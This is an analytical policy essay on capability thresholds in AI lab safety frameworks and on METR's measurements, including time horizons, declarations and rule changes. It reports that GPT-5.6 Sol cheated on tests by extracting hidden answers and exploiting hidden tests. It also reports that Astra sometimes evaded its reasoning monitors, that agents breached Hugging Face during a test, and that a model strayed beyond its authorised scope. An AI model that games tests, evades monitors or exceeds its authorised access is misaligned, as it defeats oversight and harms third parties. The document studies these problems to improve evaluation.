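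### Fixing the conditions before the run

METR (2026) ran into an awkward scoring problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate answers containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

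| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Against a 16-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts removed some of the most informative long tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

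The right rule for scoring cheating depends partly on the harm. An answer copied from a hidden file is little evidence that a model can automate research, but finding the file is evidence that it can hack. Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon, so a company hoping to stay below a threshold would have little reason to reduce the cheating. A tester can repair the faulty task and run it again, but METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often models cheat, so these also need to be set in advance.

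All three estimates are above an alert line of 5.7 hours, so the developer would have had to look more closely however the scoring dispute was settled. The dispute would still have affected whether the developer had to stop.

Harnesses can make just as much difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. If a rule had set a line at 80%, Astra would have crossed it only on the second harness.

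The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but a safety threshold should rest on the strongest result, because customers may have better tools and attackers will look for them. METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the larger, scored set. This lets testers get good performance from a model without tuning the setup to that set.

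The result also depends on the required success rate. METR's first time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 h 49 min at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 2 h 17 min and 25 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A rule based on the 50% horizon would therefore have registered a doubling between the two models, but almost no change if it had used the 80% horizon.

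Opus 4.5 was also closer to dangerous ability than its 50% horizon suggests. Fitting METR's curve through its two horizons gives k ≈ 0.58 and a predicted success rate of about 33% on 16-hour tasks. In the intrusion example, that rate implies expected harm of about $13 million a year, even though the model's horizon is less than a third of the intervention line. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only an occasional success, while a company that hands research over to a model needs it to succeed nearly every time. Whoever sets the line has to decide which of these cases it is meant to address.

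A rule must also state whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a score may not hold in ordinary use, whatever the test conditions.

### Noise and repeated runs

Even when every condition is fixed, chance can still affect whether a model reaches the line. On a test with 100 tasks and a line at 50 successes, a model whose true success rate is 45% reaches the line about 18% of the time, while a model at 55% falls short about 13% of the time. The second figure is lower because a score of exactly 50 counts as reaching the line.

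Repeated runs can make this better or worse, depending on the rule for combining their results. The table assumes five independent runs, each with 100 fresh tasks.

| Rule | 45% model counts as over | 55% model counts as under |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first run only | 18% | 13% |
| Any run over the line is a crossing | 64% | Under 0.1% |
| All five runs must be over | Under 0.1% | 51% |
| At least three runs must be over | 5% | 2% |
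| Pool all 500 tasks | 1% | 1% |

Without a rule set in advance, a developer can run the test several times and report whichever result it likes. If its model's true score is 55%, it has about an even chance of getting at least one result below the line in five runs. A rule set in advance prevents selective reporting and lets the regulator decide which error to guard against. Treating a model as over the line if any run exceeds it is sensible for an alert line, while pooling the runs is better for an intervention line, where both errors are serious.

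Running the same 100 tasks five times reduces the error in a model's score much less than running five different sets of 100 tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeats average out luck only on the mixed third, and they can't reduce the error that comes from which tasks the test happens to contain. If the model has an even chance on each mixed task, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points after one run and 4.3 after five runs of the same tasks. Using five different sets would reduce it to 2.2.

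METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a project on which volunteers had already made large gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out, on careful checking, to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

A rule also has to cover the uncertainty that remains. On a single run of 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval is about 10 points either side of the score. If the whole interval has to fall on one side of the 50% line, a model is clear only if it scores 40 or less and has crossed only if it scores 60 or more. Scores from 41 to 59 are inconclusive, so the rule needs a default for them. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 385 tasks.

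Real results often fall in this middle range. METR estimated 2 h 42 min for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min. The central estimate is well below an alert line of 5 h 42 min, but the top of the interval is just above it. An alert rule based on the upper end would have triggered closer testing.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set it at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate falls on the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides.

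The definition is also unclear. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and counting only that share lowers the central estimate to around 1.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the company's policy and thought the company had already crossed the line. There would have been less room for dispute if the rule had specified in advance which end of the range counts and what share of the speed-up to include.

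### Where the scale ends

A test can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

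In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The intervention line in the example is therefore at the edge of the reliable range. The test could show that a weak model was well below 16 hours, but it could hardly show that a strong one was above. Some thresholds in company policies are even further beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. One of Meta's scenarios, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds*, involves vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Even for one person, a month is about 160 working hours.

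Longer tasks are the obvious answer, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. METR also needs several attempts to get a reliable average. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,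 its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The weak results on judgement matter for a threshold on automated research, because choosing what to work on is part of research. A long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark doesn't show that a model can do that part. Extending the scale with estimated times also adds a source of error, since any error in the estimates directly affects the horizon.

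Others have tried to get past the ceiling by extrapolating. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd made the estimate by converting scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into horizons. It may be a reasonable guess, but it assumes that the relationship between the two measures continues beyond the tasks anyone has tested, so it would be risky to make a legal duty depend on it.

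A rule should therefore specify how to treat a model when the test can no longer show that it is below the line. The cautious choice is to treat the model as over the line. That will produce false alarms, but it gives developers a reason to pay for harder tasks.

### What a test report should state

A reader can't judge a claim that a model has crossed a line, or has stayed below it, unless the report states at least the following:

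- The line, the harm it comes from and the date on which the company fixed it.
- The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were off. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails.
- The harness, the prompts and the limits on time and tokens, with an account of how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.
- The number of tasks, how many runs the testers made, the result of every run and the rule for combining them.
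- How the testers scored cheating, and what the result would have been under the other scoring rules.
- The interval around the result, and the highest value the test can measure reliably.
- Any other evidence that influenced the conclusion.
- Who could edit the report, and what they removed.

The last two often matter as much as the score. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it trusted none of its own three figures and relied instead on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also did not rely on the horizon alone. METR named the two dangers it was considering, automated AI research and models that replicate on their own, and said it had found no critical changes in how OpenAI trained or built the model.

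OpenAI had the right to review and approve the Sol report before publication. METR disclosed this, said the review had not changed its conclusions, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report, calling it proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. When a company has to withhold evidence, the testers can at least mark which conclusions the published data support without it.

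## Declaring a crossing, acting on it and changing the rule

After a test report is finished, someone has to declare that the model has reached a capability threshold before safeguards start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make that declaration for their own models, after comparing several kinds of evidence with a written description of the capability.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

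The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

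Neither threshold includes a specific test. Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, then switched to requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed often. Staff now assess the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

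OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company can't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group then advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

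Google DeepMind gives a single test score a more definite role. A score that passes the alert threshold on one of its early-warning tests can start an assessment, but it doesn't decide the outcome. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the capability level itself.

These frameworks differ more than they appear to. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of 12 company policies, of which nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but left the threshold undecided, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber has no equivalent at the other two companies. If all three built models with identical hacking skills, only OpenAI might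 have to declare a crossing at that level. Anterola and colleagues found more agreement on automated AI research, where they think one minimum threshold, based on the speed of AI progress, could cover all three companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it graded did not make clear who could make or veto the final decision. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail.

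### Declaring without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg report. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber capabilities, again as a precaution.

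An example shows why companies do this. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. Tests place six models clearly above the threshold, and five of those have the capability. They place 75 clearly below, including one that has it. The other 19 are uncertain, and four of those have it.

| Rule | Models flagged | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare only when the evidence is clear | 6 | 5 | 1 |
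| Also declare when the evidence is uncertain | 25 | 1 | 16 |

The second rule is better if safeguards impose little burden and missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic, but it makes the declaration less informative. If the company publishes only the label, a flagged model has a 36% chance of being dangerous. If it also reveals which declarations are precautionary, readers can tell that the chance is 21% for models flagged as a precaution and 83% for the other flagged models.

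Two companies in a similar position can also choose different labels. OpenAI declared a crossing for GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, although it hadn't demonstrated one. Five days later, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It nevertheless published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which covered some of the same ground as the case it would have had to make after a crossing. Counting declared crossings would therefore give a misleading comparison of the two companies.

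OpenAI was clearer about its next large model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. The company made its final decision 25 days later.

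OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, sets out the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

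This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and the perfect test score is the weakest part of it. But the evidence doesn't quite match the written threshold. One way to reach Critical is to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's published examples cover very few systems, and the company describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than working without human intervention. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. Declaring the crossing was still the cautious choice, but outsiders can't confirm from the published examples that Astra met every part of the definition.

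In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The wording matters here because the two thresholds describe different people as well as different weapons. A test that compares novices with and without the model could help establish CB-1 but would reveal little about CB-2. For CB-2, someone has to judge whether the model could replace a rare specialist through every stage of a weapons project, which no safe experiment can test directly.

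### What the declarations changed

| Declaration | Status | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology, July 2025 | Precaution | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber, February 2026 | Precaution | Refusal training, automated filters and later checks for misuse |
| Astra, possibly Critical in cyber, 7 August 2026 | Not ruled out | Tighter security, wider monitoring and a pause for work that fell short of the new standard |
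| Astra, Critical in cyber, 1 September 2026 | Judged to meet the threshold | Release with restricted access to its advanced cyber capabilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 but not CB-2, September 2026 | Above one line, below the other | ASL-3 protections or stronger |

OpenAI still released Astra two days after the Critical declaration, having concluded that its safeguards were good enough. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems, a drawback OpenAI acknowledged.

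It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, because the framework doesn't state what refusal rate would be enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any requests it didn't refuse would still have had to get past separate filters. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 standard for High on similar grounds, because phrases like "sufficiently minimize" leave unclear how much assurance the company needs.

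One safeguard also became less reliable with the new model. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that Astra writes before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A framework should therefore require a company to retest its safeguards on each new model. The result doesn't show that the release was a mistake, because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions in other tests.

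Changes to training are harder to attribute to the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But the 7 August finding did lead OpenAI to begin monitoring all use of Astra with software tools, which it had previously required only in training and testing.

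The break-in also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and in July OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level. The policy therefore did not require these safeguards for the model that had already caused real harm during testing.

OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is more precise than its capability thresholds. If an automated monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

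Companies can also hold a model back because of its behaviour, which no capability threshold covers. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the safeguards for using new models inside the company.

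### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards in place. The company had also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

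Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and moved protecting its models against theft by the most capable attackers into the second group.

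Anthropic still promises to delay development in some narrow circumstances. One promise applies if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic must match those measures before going ahead. Neither promise requires a pause if rivals are close behind and lack strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it leaves that decision to its own judgement.

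A second argument is that a company has a reason not to declare a crossing if doing so triggers very expensive safeguards or a halt. WHO's critics suspected similar pressures in 2009, when declaring a pandemic could activate vaccine contracts. Anthropic thinks it can be more candid about risk if a frank assessment doesn't automatically stop its work.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept much of this but see several dangers. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. Reporting high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitment without copying the new reports. Williams and Freund think that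 a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund add that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They ended up favouring the change more than they had at first, particularly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. On balance, they also prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

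The point about incentives is persuasive, but removing the consequence is only one way to address it. Another is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's current policy goes only part of the way, requiring outside review when the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of the public version of its report. A company that wanted to avoid the review would still have a reason not to declare a crossing.

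### Correction or loosening?

A company may change a rule because the measure failed, for example because it flagged harmless models or because nobody could apply it reliably. It may also do so because obeying the rule had become burdensome. These motives are hard to tell apart, since a company usually discovers a threshold's faults as its models approach it.

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to study because the company publishes old versions of its policy and usually gives reasons for changes. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, which triggers more testing instead of stronger protections. This looks like a correction, since Anthropic explained that those abilities, at the level it first chose, didn't call for stronger protections.

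Other changes came just as a rule was about to matter, or soon after Anthropic had failed to meet one:

| Change | Reason given | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests every six months instead of three, October 2024 | The shorter interval led to rushed testing | The latest tests had finished three days late |
| Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Misuse by many users was a likelier danger than theft by a few employees | Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
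| AI R&D-4 replaced by a higher threshold, February 2026 | Part of a general rewrite | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out AI R&D-4 |
| Threshold for novel weapons revised, May 2026 | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Released before Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic judged to be below the new line |

The February 2026 change deserves the most suspicion. Under the old rule, if a model had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. The new threshold is much higher, since it is met only when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and a similar argument now appears among the recommendations to the industry. Anthropic had a real measurement problem, because by its own account the judgement had become too subjective, but it could have treated the uncertain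 model as over the threshold, as it had with Claude Opus 4. Its regular Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis, so the practical loss may be smaller than the change in the threshold suggests.

The new threshold has been hard to apply too. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, which such a trend wouldn't show. The exclusion fits that purpose, but some readers would have counted this case as a crossing.

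To judge changes like these, outsiders need the exact wording of each dated version, marked-up comparisons that show deleted sentences, and an explanation of which cases the old rule got wrong. As of May 2026, Anthropic's website offered comparisons for several minor updates but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without change logs and reasons, observers can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening.

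The most informative way to record a rule change would be for the company to apply the old and new rules to past cases, using the same models and evidence, and publish every verdict that changed and the safeguards that would have changed as a result. For example, Anthropic could report whether Claude Opus 5.5 would have reached the earlier threshold for novel weapons. If the new rule reverses only verdicts that later evidence had shown to be wrong, it is probably a correction. If it mainly spares the company from safeguards it would soon have had to adopt, readers should want a very good reason. An outside reviewer should check the verdicts, because a company can be as selective with old evidence as with new evidence.

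OpenAI will have an opportunity to do this. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra are obvious cases to re-run. If the new version would put any of them at a lower level, OpenAI should publish the reason with the new version.

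## Using more than one measure

The best argument for using a single metric is that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. If scores in mathematics, coding and biology rise together, a company can track one of them and learn most of what the others would show.

### The general factor

Psychologists have found that people's scores on very different mental tests, from reaction time to general knowledge, correlate positively, so one general factor can summarise much of the variation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same pattern among AI models: a model that does better on one test tends to do better on others.

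David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analysed two public leaderboards, the larger with 1,232 models, and attributed 85% of the variance in scores to a single factor. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the variance and three together explained about 97%. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

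These percentages depend on which models a researcher includes. A sample ranging from tiny to very large models will show a strong general factor, because the large models beat the tiny ones at almost everything. A regulator mostly compares models near the frontier, which differ less in general ability, so their particular strengths account for more of the difference between them.

Even 15% unexplained variance is a lot for a safety threshold. Suppose scores on a biology test have a standard deviation of 20 points and general ability explains 85% of their variance. The unexplained part of the scores then has a standard deviation of about 8 points (20 × √0.15). If that part follows a bell curve, about one model in 40 will score at least 15 points higher than its general ability predicts.

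The differences between models that a general score misses aren't random. A company that sells to drug researchers, for example, will train its model to be especially good at biology. A general score is enough to decide which models to examine, but a decision about biological safeguards requires a test of biology.

### Five answers to one question

Reasonable measures of automated AI research can differ widely. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. During 2026, the company also published several other figures on how much AI contributes to its research. In the table, only the doubling is a real threshold, and the others are thresholds a drafter might plausibly have chosen.

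| Measure | Reading in 2026 | What it measures | Possible line | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Over 80% (May) | Share of the code added to Anthropic's systems that Claude wrote | AI writes most of the code | Yes |
| One training-code task | About 52 times (April) | How much faster Claude made one piece of training code run | AI doubles the speed of a research task | Yes, by far |
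| Research that Claude "led" | 26% (August) | Share of research work in which Claude took the lead under human supervision | AI leads most of the research | No |
| Anthropic's view of its own pace | No sustained doubling (September) | Progress of its models as a whole | AI doubles the pace of progress | No |
| METR's estimate of that pace | 1.9 times (October) | Growth in benchmark scores compared with the earlier rate | AI doubles the pace of progress | Too close to call |

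Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different parts of the work. Suppose writing code takes up 40 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project still takes 64 days, so it is about 1.6 times as fast overall. If coding were instant, the project would be about 1.7 times as fast. If the kind of optimisation in the training-code task takes up 5% of the work, a 52-fold improvement speeds up the whole project by about 5%.

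The amount of code is also a poor guide to its value. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggested that AI code might be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI might also make people much faster at writing minor programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. One version of METR's calculation, which allowed for AI helping more with low-stakes code, still gave a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. The company's gain could be smaller, since researchers also have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

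Staff gave the highest estimates. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Writing in May about a different survey, METR (2026) also recalled that people in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

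### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the pace directly. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other defensible ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

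The measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz points out, and 1.7 in its later card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A threshold on the pace of progress therefore has to cover internal models, or a company could be well past it before any published figure showed this.

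A faster rise in scores also doesn't prove that AI caused it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores might have come from the company catching up with its rivals, or from an unusually large one-off increase in its training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration it found, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed, especially in late 2025.

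Reporting only whether an estimate is above or below a threshold hides how close it is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

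METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

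The pace of progress is the measure most closely tied to the danger, but estimating it takes months of scores. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so it would make a better alert threshold, provided someone other than Anthropic's own models did the rating. The share of merged code was useful earlier but now has little room to rise.

Outsiders know these figures only because Anthropic decided to publish them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to share such information publicly, though they would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to how companies manage the risks. They also support preparing thresholds in advance for automated research. Crossing one would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

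### "Either" and "both"

A policy that uses several measures needs a rule for when they disagree. OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" does not specify one. With two tests, the simplest options are to act if either crosses its threshold, or only if both do.

Suppose two tests each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under an "either" rule, a dangerous model goes unflagged only if both tests miss it, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so sensitivity is 96%. Both tests clear a harmless model 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 19%. Under a "both" rule, sensitivity is 80% × 80% = 64% and the false alarm rate is 10% × 10% = 1%. The last two columns assume 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

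| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Models flagged | Flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% | 17 | 47% |
| Either test | 96% | 19% | 27 | 36% |
| Both tests | 64% | 1% | 7 | 88% |

An "either" rule suits an alert line, where a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A "both" rule misses more than a third of the dangerous models, so it makes sense only where acting on a false alarm would do serious harm. It is also easier to game, since a developer can avoid triggering it by keeping one score down.

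Assuming that the tests' errors are independent probably overstates the benefit of a second test. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the "either" rule catches 88% of dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of 14.5%, and the "both" rule catches 72% with a rate of 5.5%. If the tests always make the same errors, the second test adds nothing, and each rule catches 80% with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

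The correlation between the tests' errors matters here, not the correlation between scores that produces a general factor. Two tests can rank models almost identically because both track ability, yet be wrong about different models. Even very different tests, such as one for biology and one for hacking, may both give scores that are too low if the testers use a weak harness, or if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. A second test is most useful when a different team runs it with different tools.

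Adding more tests increases false alarms if any single alarm triggers action, and increases missed dangerous models if every test must raise an alarm. With ten independent tests of this quality, the first rule would flag 65% of harmless models, and the second would catch only 11% of dangerous ones.

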